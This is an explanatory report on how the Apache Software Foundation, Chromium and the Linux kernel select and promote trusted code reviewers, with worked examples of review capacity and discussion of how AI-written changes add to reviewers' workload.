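# How open-source projects promote trusted reviewers, and whether human review can keep pace with AI output

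## What a trusted reviewer is and why projects ration the role

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, use and modify. Anyone, including a stranger, can propose a change to a large open-source project, from a one-line bug fix to a whole new feature. Depending on the project, developers call this a patch, a pull request or a change list. Far fewer people can add changes to the main repository, which stores the official copy of the code and every past version. Permission to do so is called the commit right, and a person who holds it is a committer. Someone other than the author normally reads a change and judges whether the project should accept it. A trusted reviewer is a person whose approval, by rule or custom, counts towards accepting the change.

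Projects give out this role sparingly. *How to Gain Commit Rights in Modern Top Open Source Communities?* (Tan, Gong and colleagues, 2024) examined 43 popular projects hosted on GitHub that publish rules for becoming a committer. Committers made up about 30% of the developers in these communities, but only around 2% of the developers who started outside gained commit rights after a period of contributing. These figures suggest that most committers had commit rights from the start, as founders or company staff might.

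### Three projects

The Apache Software Foundation is an American charity, formed in 1999, that houses separate projects such as the Apache web server, the logging library Log4j and many systems for storing and processing data. According to its *FY2026 Annual Report*, 10,225 committers work across 302 projects. The foundation doesn't pay anyone to write software. Volunteers do the work, though companies that use the code pay some of them a salary for it.

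Chromium is the open-source browser code used by Google's Chrome and hundreds of other projects. Google made more than 100,000 commits (recorded changes) to it in 2024, about 94% of the total (Sreekanta, *Announcing Supporters of Chromium-based Browsers*, 2025). Microsoft made 45.7% of the 2025 contributions from outside Google, and the software consultancy Igalia made 19.9% (Igalia, *Doing Our Share for the Web in 2025*, 2026). These figures cover who wrote changes, not who reviewed them, but they make it likely that employers, above all Google, also pay for most of the reviewing.

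The Linux kernel is the part of the Linux operating system that controls the hardware and shares it among programs. On 1 November 2026, its source had about 41.6 million lines (Slashdot, *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History*, 2026). Version 7.3, released two weeks earlier, included 18,765 changes from 3,021 developers (Vaughan-Nichols, *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever*, 2026). No single company pays for the work. The Linux news site LWN identified at least 195 employers whose staff contributed to version 6.15, released in May 2025. Intel contributed the most, with 12.0% of changes, while Google contributed 6.7% and people working without an employer's backing contributed 6.4%.

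### One change, from posting to merging

Suppose a newcomer to the Linux kernel writes a fix for a network card's driver, the code the kernel uses to run the card. According to the kernel documentation's *How the development process works*, the newcomer emails the change to the networking mailing list, where any developer may comment, and posts a corrected version if the comments call for one.

A maintainer then has to accept the fix. Each kernel maintainer is responsible for an area of code, accepts changes to it and usually passes them upwards. The driver may have its own maintainer, and Linux kernel documentation's *Feature and driver maintainers* requires that person to review every change that touches only that driver, however trivial. The maintainer for networking as a whole keeps a separate copy of the kernel source and adds the fix to it. The fix also goes into linux-next, a trial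 version that combines many maintainers' pending work, where clashes with other people's changes can show up.

Each release cycle opens with a merge window of about two weeks, when the networking maintainer asks Linus Torvalds, the only person who can merge changes into the kernel's main repository, to take the whole batch. Torvalds closely examines some of the changes and generally trusts the maintainers for the rest. He directly chose only 112 of the more than 9,500 changes in version 2.6.38, released in 2011. Kernel developers call this a "chain of trust", in which each maintainer relies on the maintainers below. The chain rarely has more than two or three links. A minor fix can pass through it quickly, but a large, disputed change can take years. Most maintainers also have day jobs, so even a change that nobody objects to may wait.

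Git, the program in which the kernel and most other projects keep their history, records two names for every change. As Tan and colleagues explain, the author wrote the change and the committer put it in. Here the newcomer is the author and the maintainer who applied the fix is the committer, so the newcomer gets the credit but gains no rights.

Other projects follow different steps. A Chromium developer uploads a change to Gerrit, a web tool for code review, gets the necessary approvals there, and sends the change through the Commit Queue, Chromium's automated route into the repository. According to the Apache Software Foundation, a committer on one of its projects can merge a change without prior approval, and the committee that runs the project can then accept or reject it, although each project can set stricter rules.

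### Advice and approval

The word "review" covers both advice and approval. In advisory review, a person reads a change and gives an opinion, which the project may use or ignore. In approval, the reviewer decides whether the change goes in.

The Linux kernel's Reviewed-by tag is part of advisory review. It is a line in a change's description in which a person vouches for having reviewed the change and found no serious technical problems remaining. In *RFC*, a mailing-list discussion about what the tag should mean, Dreier (2007) argued that anyone should be able to give one. Dreier added that the tag's weight in the final decision might depend on who gave it, but that the project should not try to formalise this. The rule today is similar in that any interested reviewer who has done the work may offer the tag, provided they are a "person with known identity". Kozlowski specified this restriction,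 which excludes software tools, in *docs*, an amendment to the guide for contributors listed under 25 May 2026 in the Linux kernel documentation log. According to the same guide, tags from people known to understand the area and to review thoroughly will normally improve a change's chances.

A 2015 exchange among kernel developers about recruiting reviewers shows how much a tag's value depends on who gives it. Rostedt (2015), in *Recruitment (Reviewers, Testers, Maintainers, Hobbyists)*, described receiving tags with no commentary from strangers and called them "worthless". An equally bare tag from Masami Hiramatsu, a developer whose opinion Rostedt had asked for, was good news because it meant that Hiramatsu had looked and found nothing wrong. Rostedt also withheld tags after a light reading, for fear that a stupid bug would turn up later in a change with Rostedt's name on it. That fear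 is part of what makes a tag informative, because a known developer has much more reputation to lose than a stranger by vouching for bad code.

A maintainer decides whether a change goes in, even when it has a good tag. By LWN's count, only 50.2% of changes in version 6.15 carried a Reviewed-by tag. The maintainers who accepted the rest may well have read them carefully, since the tag records a reviewer's statement, not all the time people spent on the code.

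Chromium's written rules separate advice from approval. Chromium's *Code Reviews* lets any committer review any change, but the author must also get a positive review from an owner of each directory the change touches. Owners are listed in the OWNERS file for that part of the code. When owners are overloaded, authors commonly ask another committer to review the change line by line, then ask the owner for a higher-level review. The committer's review may be more thorough, but the change still cannot go in until the owner approves it.

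### What a wrong approval costs

A wrong approval lets in a change that the project should have refused or sent back, and the result is often a bug. Linux kernel developers take regressions, or faults that break something that used to work, especially seriously. They spend the six to ten weeks after the merge window fixing them, often by reverting (undoing) the change responsible. Still, according to the kernel documentation, most releases in the 5.x series went out to millions of users with a handful of known regressions. Even when developers catch a fault in time, people who had no part in the mistake spend their time fixing it.

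Requiring approval from a trusted human is a security control as well as a check on quality, because some wrong approvals would help an attacker. Chromium's developers run a bot, Rubber Stamper, that can replace a human reviewer for changes it can verify as safe, such as translation files and clean reverts. They deliberately gave it no power to approve on behalf of owners. If it had both powers, anyone able to create a revert could land it without a second person, which could allow "the silent revert of security patches", the example given in Chromium's rules.

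A fault in popular code can also affect many other programs. Log4j is a component built into other software, and the Apache Software Foundation writes of the "global impact" of Log4Shell, a vulnerability in it. A more careful reviewer may or may not have caught that flaw.

Choosing the wrong reviewer is worse than approving one wrong change, because the role is a standing permission. A reviewer who approves five changes a week makes about 250 decisions a year, and people further up the chain of trust will recheck only a few of them. So projects want evidence of judgement before they grant the role. One good change shows that a person can write code, but it is weak evidence that they will notice problems in other people's code, turn down a colleague's work when they should, or still be around in a year to deal with the consequences.

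The three projects look for this evidence in similar places. Chromium's owners must show "excellent judgment" and must already have been doing an owner's work before they get the title. The Linux kernel documentation calls it a red flag if a proposed maintainer has never sent an email to the list or wrote none of the code in question. Apache's founding developers looked for commitment and the temperament to work well with others, particularly in disagreements. Each Apache project elects its own committers, and the Apache Software Foundation warns that merit in one project does not necessarily transfer to another.

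A project that is too cautious about promoting people keeps out some reviewers with poor judgment, but it also loses the hours that good ones would have given. The kernel's guidance is that every piece of code, no matter how trivial, should have at least two maintainers, to spread the burden, allow for holidays and prevent burnout. The Apache Software Foundation worries about projects that centre on a few individuals who work virtually without review, and it attributes its early growth to seeing newcomers as people who wanted to help rather than as rivals for a position.

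### Review capacity

Review capacity is the amount of human review that a project can supply in a given time. If *N* reviewers spend an average of *h* hours a week reviewing, capacity is *N* × *h* hours a week.

Reviewers' workloads vary widely around the average. Some kernel maintainers handle changes almost as a full-time job, while others look after one driver and may see a single change in a month or a quarter. Suppose a project has 20 trusted reviewers, of whom four give 20 hours a week each and sixteen give 2 hours each. Its capacity is 4 × 20 + 16 × 2 = 112 hours a week, an average of 5.6 hours per reviewer. If an approval takes half an hour and each change needs one, the project can handle 224 changes a week. If each change needs two approvals, as Chromium requires when the author is not a committer, it can handle 112.

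In this project, the number of reviewers is a poor guide to capacity. If the project promotes five more people who each give 2 hours a week, it gains 25% more reviewers but only 9% more capacity. If one of the four busiest reviewers leaves instead, it loses 5% of its reviewers and 18% of its capacity.

The formula also somewhat overestimates capacity, because reviewers cannot always substitute for one another. An owner of one Chromium directory may have spare time while changes pile up in another directory where they cannot approve them. Advisory review can increase capacity. If someone else's careful reading cuts the approver's time from thirty minutes to fifteen, the invented project's 20 trusted reviewers can handle 448 changes a week, though each change still needs one of them.

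If 300 changes arrive each week, and each needs one approval and half an hour of review, the project falls behind by 76 changes a week and has 760 waiting after ten weeks, unless the reviewers read faster, work longer or turn changes away unread. AI tools that write code can increase the number of changes without adding any trusted reviewers, and a project that wants more reviewers has to find and promote them. How long does it take a contributor to become a trusted reviewer? And can the pool of trusted reviewers grow as fast as the AI-written work that reaches it, after accounting for the people who leave and the hours new members actually give?

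## Apache: commit rights granted by a vote on merit

At the Apache Software Foundation, committers are the trusted reviewers, and the people who already run a project choose new ones by vote. The practice goes back to the Apache web server, whose developers gave direct access to the code to people they felt had "earned" it. The foundation calls the principle "meritocracy", or government by merit.

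### Four roles

A contributor is anyone who uses a project's software and also helps the project. Most people start by reporting a problem or answering another user's question, according to the Apache Software Foundation's *The ASF contributor ladder*. Contributors don't need anyone's permission, and they can propose changes, comment on other people's changes and vote on releases, though their votes are only advisory.

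A committer can merge other people's changes as well as their own. The Project Management Committee (PMC), which runs the project, decides who becomes a committer and can reverse a committer's decisions about code.

PMC members are committers who also have a binding vote on releases and new committers. The PMC chooses its new members. The foundation's board had 72 hours to object to each appointment until it dropped that waiting period in September 2022, according to the Apache Software Foundation's *PMC Membership Change Process*. Removing a PMC member against their will still requires a board decision.

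Members of the foundation elect its nine-person board each year. They can also nominate new members and vote on each nominee. They usually look for a year or more of involvement, according to the Apache Software Foundation, and nearly all successful candidates are already committers, although the rules don't require it. Membership gives a person a say in how the foundation works but no extra authority over any project's code, because the board leaves technical decisions to each PMC.

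### One nomination, from proposal to account

Any member of a project management committee (PMC) may propose a contributor as a committer, such as someone who has spent several months fixing bugs and helping newcomers on the mailing list. The Apache Software Foundation's *Adding committers* describes a process in which the PMC first discusses the candidate on its private mailing list, so that members can speak frankly. They still have some reason to be polite, because a candidate who later joins the PMC can read the discussion.

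If most of the people who reply are in favour, a PMC member calls a vote. It runs for a week, longer than the 72 hours the foundation recommends as a general minimum. The candidate needs at least three votes in favour, written "+1", and no vetoes. A veto is a vote against, written "-1", and it blocks the nomination however many members vote in favour, unless the member who cast it withdraws it.

The Apache Software Foundation's documents conflict on whether one member can veto a new committer. The *ASF Glossary* restricts vetoes to changes in code or documentation, and the foundation's general voting rules settle procedural questions by simple majority unless a project or policy states otherwise. Some projects choose committers by majority, and in those projects a candidate with ten votes for and one against would get in. The difference matters because objections to people are hard to test.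 Someone who vetoes a code change must give a technical reason, which the PMC can rule invalid, but a member who doubts a candidate's temperament can't offer that kind of proof.

After a successful vote, the PMC invites the candidate privately, so they can decline without public embarrassment. A new committer then signs an Individual Contributor License Agreement, a contract that lets the foundation release their work under the Apache licence while they keep the copyright. They may need to talk to their employer first, since some employers have rights over code staff write in their own time. Once the foundation has recorded the agreement, creating the account may take a week or two, according to the Apache Software Foundation's *Guide for new project committers*. The PMC then announces the new committer on the project's public list.

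These formalities take only weeks. Most of the delay in promotion comes earlier, while the contributor builds a record and waits for a PMC member to propose them.

### What a PMC looks for

Much of the evidence that the foundation asks PMCs to weigh has little to do with code. PMCs consider how candidates respond to criticism and whether they explain things clearly, answer questions on the mailing list and respect other people's ideas. They also consider whether candidates have stayed with the project through difficult arguments and helped with dull chores. The technical criteria are a general understanding of the project and patches that a committer can apply after only a cursory review. Reviewing other people's changes is not on the list, although the foundation recommends it elsewhere to contributors who hope to become committers.

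People can also earn the role through design, documentation, user support, publicity or organising events. The foundation describes a committer as someone "committed" to the project, whether or not they commit code. Some committers may therefore never review a code change, even though they have the right to approve one.

A strong record does not guarantee promotion. The Apache Software Foundation's *Becoming a committer* warns contributors that they can "do everything listed here for years, and still not become a committer", because individuals on the PMC make the decision and "do things for their own reasons". The foundation also tells contributors not to think of the role as a reward. A PMC adds a committer because it expects the project to benefit.

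The foundation advises PMCs to lean towards inviting people early. It sees "very little risk" in this because a project can reverse a committer's errors, whereas a contributor who waits too long may get frustrated and leave for good. It also says that setting the bar too high has killed many projects, but gives no examples or figures.

The argument about reversible errors works best for faults that someone catches before a release. Undoing a bad change in the repository does not repair the computers that already run it. Apache has another check at the release stage. At least three PMC members must vote for a release, and votes in favour must outnumber votes against. But the voters mainly check that the release follows the foundation's rules and that the software works, and they don't normally read every change again.

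### Why merit belongs to a person and lasts

The foundation gives roles to individuals, not to employers. A committer who changes jobs keeps the commit right, and the old employer cannot pass it to a replacement. This protects projects from commercial control, because a company can pay people to contribute but cannot make them committers. The foundation also wants committers from a range of employers, since a project whose developers all work for one company could lose them all at once.

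Apache describes merit as cumulative. Merit is a person's work for the project and the respect they have earned from their peers, and they keep both if they take a year off. They can still lose merit by breaking the community's rules or ethics. Lasting merit suits volunteers, who set their own priorities and may have much less time after starting a new job or having a baby.

According to the Apache Software Foundation's *Committers' FAQs*, "Committer status and merit never expire", but the foundation may deactivate a committer's account for security reasons after a period of inactivity, usually six months or more. Most projects let the person apply to the PMC to regain access. Some also have "emeritus" committers, who contributed in the past but can no longer give the project much time.

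### Written criteria at Beam and Airflow

Each PMC sets its own standards, and some publish them. Beam, a system for writing data-processing jobs, requires no minimum period or number of contributions. Apache Beam's *Attributes of a Beam committer* describes a committer as someone who accepts feedback, applies the project's standards when reviewing, and knows when to merge a change and when to leave the decision to someone else. The PMC assesses candidates using mailing-list archives, repository statistics, the reviews they have given and received, and PMC members' first-hand experience. It then decides by majority vote, according to Apache Beam's *Become a Beam Committer*.

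Apache Airflow, which schedules and runs data-processing jobs, has more specific criteria. Its *Committers and PMC members* calls for at least three months of consistent contribution, visible participation in discussions, and help for other contributors, including reviews of their code. Successful candidates typically also meet several other criteria, such as testing versions before release, leading a major proposal, or understanding several areas of the software.

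These criteria have become stricter. In an earlier version of the document, Apache Airflow asked for contributions over the "last few months" and did not list reviewing other people's code among the criteria for committers. In both versions, a person can become a committer without changing any code, but the current one adds that such exceptions are rare. Airflow contributors can therefore tell more easily than Beam contributors whether they have met the minimum, though neither project promises to promote everyone who does.

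Under Airflow's written rules, a person should spend another three months as a committer before joining the PMC, so the shortest route to the PMC takes six months. Candidates should also have voted consistently on at least the last three releases. If the vote on a candidate fails, a PMC member other than the proposer can mentor the candidate, helping them improve and gathering the missing evidence.

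Other projects combine the two promotions. Some make every new committer a PMC member automatically. The Traffic Server project, which develops web caching software, holds one vote and lets the successful candidate become only a committer or take both roles, according to the Apache Software Foundation.

Combining the roles gives the project more people who can propose new committers. It may also make a PMC hesitate to elect someone it would trust with the code but not yet with running the project. Where the roles are separate, many committers can remain outside the PMC. Solr, a search server, had 99 committers and 62 PMC members in February 2026, according to its report to the Apache Software Foundation. Since every PMC member is also a committer, 37 committers had no binding vote.

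### Review before or after the commit

The project's review policy determines what a new committer may do alone. Under commit-then-review, committers make changes at their own discretion, and others review them afterwards. If another committer vetoes a change on technical grounds, its author has to undo it. Under review-then-commit, a change needs approval before it goes in. The foundation considers commit-then-review useful for rapid prototyping but accepts that it may let more bugs through.

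Under commit-then-review, new committers have to judge their own work. Their changes no longer need someone else's approval first, and the foundation advises them to take more care than they did before and to ask when they are unsure. They also need to read other committers' changes, because later review happens only if somebody chooses to do it. Under review-then-commit, new committers' own changes still have to wait for approval. The main change is that they can now approve other people's work, so the project gains review capacity only if they spend time doing so.

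The foundation's formal version of review-then-commit requires every change to receive three votes in favour and no vetoes, and each vote in favour strongly implies that the voter has tested the change. The invented project in the previous section could supply 224 half-hour approvals a week, which is enough for only 74 changes at three approvals each.

Some projects use the same name for a much lighter rule. Christopher, a developer on the data-processing project Fluo, told its mailing list that Fluo was not following the foundation's definition, because in practice one committer other than the author reviewed each change. He thought this was fine but worried that Fluo had too few active reviewers and that work could stall when people were busy. One suggestion was to switch officially to commit-then-review while still encouraging early reviews. Ambari, which manages clusters of computers,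 also asks for one independent reviewer, but its *How to Commit* specifies a committer who knows the affected area.

Beam also used to require a committer to review every change, even one by another committer, but now requires only that either the author or the reviewer be a committer. Beam's PMC chair at the time explained on the foundation's site that "if we trust someone as a committer, we should trust their choice of reviewer" (Knowles (2019), in *An approach to community building from Apache Beam*). The change takes some work away from committers and lets contributors show that they can review before they become committers.

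Solr and the search library Lucene, which shared a set of guidelines, officially use commit-then-review, although someone reviews most changes before they are committed. According to Apache Lucene/Solr's *Commit Process Guidelines*, the reviewer needs no formal role and can even approve an idea without looking at the code. If nobody responds, a committer can announce that the change will go in after two days unless someone objects. The guidelines call this a "very low bar" for a review and say the project compensates with a "high bar for becoming a committer".

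That trade-off is hard to reconcile with the foundation's advice to promote people early. A project that lets committers act alone depends much more on having chosen them well than one that checks every change, so it takes a bigger risk when it promotes someone early.

### Where the system breaks down

Even a good candidate won't be promoted unless someone proposes them. The foundation reminds PMC members not to assume that the chair or a senior colleague will do it, and according to Airflow's guidelines, a PMC cannot promote someone whose work it has not noticed.

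Apache Beam needed more people to review changes after a few committers left. In one quarter, when it had no regular process for finding candidates, it invited no new committers or project management committee (PMC) members. The PMC then published its criteria and began discussing candidates every month, with a separate thread for each person. It asked contributors it had considered whether they wanted to become committers, and offered them feedback based on the criteria. Beam invited seven committers and one PMC member in the next quarter, three more committers in the quarter after that, and at least five in the following one.

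Knowles credits the new process and reports that most of the people who received feedback went on to become committers. This is one project's account of itself, with no comparison group, and some of the seven may have been overdue for an invitation. If so, Beam was short of reviewers while capable people waited because the PMC had not yet discussed them.

Standards also vary widely. The Apache Software Foundation's *How To Become A Committer*, one project's page on the foundation's wiki, puts the usual bar at three or four decent patches, and lower in a project's early days. Apache NiFi, whose software moves data between systems, looks for several months of contributions. Some variation makes sense because a small new project needs people more urgently and a bad change there affects fewer users. But an outsider can learn little from the title "Apache committer" about how much scrutiny a person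 has passed.

Because merit lasts at Apache, committers can keep their status after they stop taking part, so the list of committers can grow while the number of active reviewers falls. This applies both to the foundation's total of more than 10,000 committers and to a single project's list. A PMC can prune its list, and Airflow may mark committers as inactive after 12 months without involvement, but inactive committers need only send an email to ask for reinstatement.

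NiFi went further in September 2025, when it adopted a policy that removes access from committers outside the PMC after a year without activity. They can get it back on request during the following year, but after two years without activity they need a new nomination and vote, so their merit does in effect expire (Apache NiFi, 2025). The committer list is still a poor guide to review capacity, because one comment on a bug report or one message to a mailing list counts as a year's activity.

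### 4,662 days to become a Solr committer

Eric Pugh's case shows how long a contributor can wait for commit rights. On 2 July 2007, Pugh opened a ticket proposing that Solr should be able to extract content from documents. He was invited to become a committer on 6 April 2020, almost 13 years later. By then he had co-written a book about Solr and co-founded a company that helps organisations build search systems.

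*Success at Apache*, by Pugh, recommends finding a very active core committer and following them like a "pilot fish", the small fish that swims alongside a shark. The contributor takes on tests, clean-up and other tasks that help with the committer's current project, and later gets some of their own proposals accepted into it. Pugh had seen this lead directly to committership many times and thought it might have brought Pugh an earlier invitation. Pugh also recommends starting with bugs that have an obvious fix, because a change whose right design is unclear probably won't get much attention.

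This strategy fits the way nominations work because a core committer who sees someone's work every week can vouch for them, while good work scattered across a large project may never give any one person enough evidence. It also favours people who help with insiders' plans over those who bring their own needs, even though the foundation encourages PMCs to look for contributors with new ways of thinking.

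Pugh's account does not show how much of the delay came from Solr's high bar, gaps in Pugh's own activity or the PMC's failure to notice. It also does not show that Pugh was ready to be a committer in 2007, since the count starts with the first ticket. Pugh presents the case as a warning to others, and statistical studies of Apache promotions are a better guide to the usual wait.

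## Chromium: committers and per-directory owners

An Apache committer can approve changes anywhere in a project. Chromium divides that authority between committers, who may review any change, and owners, who must approve changes to their own directories. A directory is a folder of source files, often for one feature. People become committers once for the whole repository, but become owners separately for each part of the code.

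### Becoming a committer

Three existing committers have to vouch for a candidate, and at least one of them must be an owner somewhere in the repository. According to Chromium's *Become a Committer*, they vouch for the candidate's "security credentials and intentions". The aim is to find people who will act in good faith and won't abuse their access.

Contributors who feel ready ask a committer who knows their work to nominate them. The nominator emails the committers' mailing list, without copying the candidate, and explains why the person should become a committer. Two other committers second the nomination. Chromium processes nominations once or twice a week, and the procedure usually takes no more than two weeks. Candidates also need a security key, which confirms their identity when they log in. People on US government restricted-party lists, and employees of companies on those lists,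 are not eligible.

Chromium used to ask prospective committers for at least 10 to 20 non-trivial changes, reviewed by at least three different people. Existing committers then had five working days to object to a nomination, and they voted if they couldn't settle the objection. In April 2026, Ravichandran (2026) announced in *Committer Requirements regarding AI code* that changes counted towards promotion had to show the candidate's own ability, even if AI had helped to write them. In September the project dropped the minimum number of changes, and the current rules don't set a period for objections either.

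The rules don't include a reason. Ladybird, another browser project, stopped accepting outsiders' code in June 2026 because, according to *Changing How We Develop Ladybird* (Kling, 2026), a substantial change no longer implies substantial effort. Chromium's developers may have had the same worry.

Chromium now relies less on a candidate's list of changes and more on whether someone knows the candidate personally. Employees of a company that already contributes to Chromium may vouch for any coworker who they know works on it as part of their job. Chromium explains that they are not vouching for the quality of the coworker's work. To vouch for anyone else, a committer should know the person well enough to trust them, which often means having met in person or on several video calls. Whoever vouches also takes responsibility for mentoring the newcomer on the community's standards.

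Becoming a committer therefore shows that three people trust someone's motives, but it is much weaker evidence of how well that person reviews code. Chromium still expects committers to approve only what they are qualified to review, and they can lose the role if they don't. But the project now tests skill mainly when it chooses owners.

Committers can also lose the role for persistent disruption. One person proposes the removal with a good reason, two others second it, and committers may vote if they can't agree. Breaking the Chromium code of conduct is another reason for removal. If a committer has been inactive on Gerrit, the code review tool, for more than a year, the project may withdraw their access for security reasons, but it will normally restore it on request.

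At Chromium, as at Apache, committer status belongs to a person. Pranke (2023), in *Clarify that people, not accounts, are committers*, wrote down this previously unwritten rule. But the link to an employer is stronger at Chromium. Colleagues who vouched for someone mainly because they worked at the same company might withdraw their support if that person leaves after a very short time.

### How OWNERS files work

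An OWNERS file covers its own directory and every directory inside it. An owner of `chrome/browser` can approve a change in `chrome/browser/profiles`, but an owner of `profiles` has no authority over the rest of `chrome/browser`. If a directory has no OWNERS file, the author checks the parent directories in turn until they find one. Chromium advises authors to pick the most specific owner available, because owners of parent directories may know less about the code.

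Developers can adjust this inheritance in several ways. An asterisk makes every committer an owner. A `per-file` rule applies only to files whose names match a pattern, so developers can let any committer approve edits to a directory's readme file while allowing only a few specialists to approve changes to its code. `set noparent` stops owners of parent directories from approving changes.

Chromium uses `set noparent` to protect some of its most sensitive files. The browser runs websites in restricted processes, which exchange messages with a more powerful process that can access the rest of the computer. A mistake in the code for those messages could help a malicious website escape its restrictions. Developers can therefore switch off inherited ownership for the files that define the messages and name a separate list of security owners. Someone who owns the whole directory then can't approve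 changes to those files unless they are also on that list. The same mechanism could reserve files that handle personal data for privacy specialists.

Because `set noparent` takes authority away from other owners, developers may use it only for approved purposes. They must contact the Chrome ATLs, a group of senior technical leads, before using it for anything other than these message files. Each special list also needs its own process for checking that its members still belong, at least whenever someone changes project or affiliation.

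Existing owners add new ones to an ordinary OWNERS file by consensus. A candidate must have been a committer for at least three months and should have made a substantial number of non-trivial changes to the directory. They should also have written or reviewed substantial work there in the past ninety days, and have time to review promptly. The standards for amount and recency can be looser for directories that developers seldom update.

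### One change that touches two directories

Suppose Maya fixes a bug in how installed web apps use browser profiles, changing files in `chrome/browser/web_applications` and `chrome/browser/profiles`. Because she isn't a committer, two committers have to approve the change, each by giving it a "+1" in Gerrit. Each directory also needs a +1 from one of its owners. Owners must be committers, so the same +1 can meet both requirements.

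| Who gives a +1 | Two committers? | An owner for each directory? | Can the change go in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner of each directory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An owner of `profiles` and a committer who owns neither directory | Yes | No | No |
| One owner of the parent directory, `chrome/browser` | No | Yes | No |
| An owner of `chrome/browser` and any other committer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If Maya were a committer, the change would need review from only one other committer, so a single owner of `chrome/browser` could approve it. If she also owned both directories, any suitably knowledgeable committer could approve it. If the fix altered one of the protected message files, someone on the security owners' list would have to approve that part, regardless of who wrote it.

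Maya may still have work to do after the approvals. Shiyi (2025) reported in *Gerrit drops +1 votes for trivial change* that Gerrit can discard votes when an author uploads a new version, even after a tiny edit. Dirk Pranke, a Chromium developer, replied that this was largely intentional, because one altered line can introduce a mistake or even an attack. Committers keep existing votes on files they haven't modified. An outsider's late correction can therefore take reviewers more time than the same correction by a committer.

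### What changed in March 2021

Until March 2021, committers could get around both requirements. They could approve their own changes and avoid the check for owner approval, because a script ran that check before submission, outside Gerrit. Contributors outside Google rarely did this, but Chromium's *Mandatory Code-Review and OWNERS*, an early notice of the new policy, acknowledges that the bypasses were more common within the company. As a first step, the project planned an auditing service that would file a bug whenever a change went in with only its author's approval.

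On 24 March 2021, Gerrit began blocking both bypasses. Committers now needed another person's review even for documentation. Senior leaders had disagreed about this requirement, but most concluded that better documentation was worth the lost time, according to Chromium's *Mandatory Code-Review and Native OWNERS*.

Some exceptions remain. A developer making the same kind of edit across the whole codebase can get permission to skip owner approval, though a second committer must still approve each change. Owners of certain widely used components can waive other owners' approval for mechanical updates that follow from changes to those components. Engineers on "gardening" duty, who keep the shared code building and passing its tests, can do the same for reverts and test fixes. A few people can also commit code directly to the repository in an emergency.

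The new policy made the rules harder to evade but also increased reviewers' work. A colleague must now review every change that a committer would once have approved alone, unless it is simple enough for the Rubber Stamper bot.

### Training an owner by shadow review

Chromium's *Expectations for chrome/browser/web_applications/OWNERS* sets out that directory's own procedure for training owners. A candidate first asks an existing owner for shadow reviews. Over the next week or so, the owner sends the candidate a few changes to review. The candidate reviews each change first, and the owner then gives feedback on that review in Gerrit, in a private message or in person. Talking in person often works better because the candidate can ask questions straight away.

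Most candidates need more than one shadow review. Once the owner is comfortable with the candidate's reviewing and the candidate has addressed any feedback, the owner writes a change that adds the candidate to the OWNERS file and justifies the choice in the change description. The usual requirements still apply, except that recent work can date from the past six months instead of ninety days.

The document includes examples of comments a good owner might make. In one, the reviewer questions a plan to add a new database, because the code already keeps information in too many places and a poor storage design would later require a difficult, risky migration. Spotting that problem takes knowledge of the whole system, which a contributor could lack even after writing many sound bug fixes. Shadow reviews test for that knowledge directly, whereas Apache's general criteria for committers don't include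 reviewing.

Shadow reviews also take little of the existing owner's time. If a candidate needs four and each takes the owner an extra half hour, training takes two hours. The new owner saves the existing owner that much time by taking over four half-hour approvals. Even so, the directory's owners want only enough colleagues to balance the load, so a contributor who could do the job may not get the title. Other directories can follow different procedures, and many may train owners less formally.

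### Trusting people sooner with less code

Limiting a reviewer's authority to one directory reduces the harm a poor choice of reviewer can do. The project only has to decide whether the person understands that part of the browser, rather than all of it.

Chromium's rules once called for six months as a committer before a contributor could become an owner. In *Restriction to become OWNER in Chromium project*, Honda (2018) objected that a contributor could know a directory well in less time and that the project was short of owners. No software enforced the limit, and another developer was already in two OWNERS files after working on Chrome for less than five months. The participants in the discussion settled on three months.

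Yuri Wiitala suggested requiring several years for the top-level directories, whose owners have authority over much more code. Peter Kasting replied that the existing owners there could be trusted to choose well, and that a fixed rule might exclude an exceptional newcomer. Pranke agreed, so the written minimum is the same for a small feature as for a directory that contains hundreds of others.

Authority over a small part of the code can still carry a large risk, because one flaw in a minor component may be enough for an attacker to compromise the browser. A committer can also supply the second approval for an outsider's change anywhere in the repository.

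### Bottlenecks and outdated lists

A directory's owners can easily become a bottleneck. meowni.ca's *Why Chromium has code owners* (2015), a developer's first-hand account, mentions an owner of the Windows interface code who did more than 500 reviews a quarter. That is about eight every working day, and this owner also wrote code.

Chromium tries to prevent delays by asking reviewers to aim to give useful feedback three times a day to an author in the same time zone, and twice a day when the time zones differ. After two working days without a reply, the author should add another reviewer. Owners aren't supposed to discourage requests by writing "slow" after their names. If they have too much to do, they should recruit more owners, but choosing and training recruits adds to the work of people who are already overloaded.

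The problem is worst where one person owns the code. In the 2018 discussion, Alexandre Courbot pointed out that a sole owner might leave or face a sudden rise in contributions before anyone else qualified. Nico Weber replied that every OWNERS file should contain at least two entries. Owners of parent directories can step in, though they may know the code less well and have many other requests.

OWNERS files can also go out of date. Chromium regularly runs a script that removes owners who have made no contributions for several quarters. With four weeks' notice, colleagues can also remove an owner who has failed to meet expectations for more than a quarter. If the owner disagrees, the removal needs three approvals and no objections, and disputes go to the Chrome ATLs. This makes an OWNERS file a better guide to active reviewers than an Apache project's list of committers, where committer status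 doesn't expire.

An OWNERS listing is still an imperfect guide. Chromium's *Remove beining, mdraz, mwarton, and weiweilin from OWNERS files* removed four people from three files because they were not committers and so should never have been listed as owners. An active owner may also review very little, because writing code in the directory satisfies the requirement for recent work.

### Dependence on one employer

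Google's staff write most of Chromium's code, so the company probably employs most of the owners too, but there appears to be no public count. Many contributors use chromium.org email addresses, and the project doesn't publish its records of who employs them.

The rules on vouching favour staff at companies that already contribute. A new Google engineer may work with dozens of committers who can vouch for a colleague, while a volunteer has to get to know three. Only Google employees can serve as gardeners, partly because the work can require non-public tools and partly because the project doesn't want to demand it of people who aren't paid for it.

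Relying on one employer helps review capacity. Google can make reviewing part of someone's job and assign more engineers when a directory falls behind, which Apache can't do with volunteers. But if Google cut the Chrome team, many directories could lose most of their owners at once. Two reviewers from the same company also provide a weaker check on decisions that serve that company's interests, even if they can catch each other's bugs.

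### AI-written changes

Byers (2025) reported in *AI coding policy* that, anecdotally, some owners were finding reviews harder by August 2025 because they were receiving more changes, some of lower quality. Byers encouraged reviewers to ask authors whether they had thoroughly reviewed their own changes before sending them.

Chromium's AI coding policy allows AI-written code but requires authors to understand it and be able to answer questions about it. They should point out any AI-assisted parts they aren't confident about. Someone who submits changes they don't understand risks losing committer status and, after a warning, may be banned. The version of the policy for Chromium 148, released in 2026, also requires people to answer human feedback themselves, so if a reviewer comments on a change created by an AI agent, the person operating the agent has to reply.

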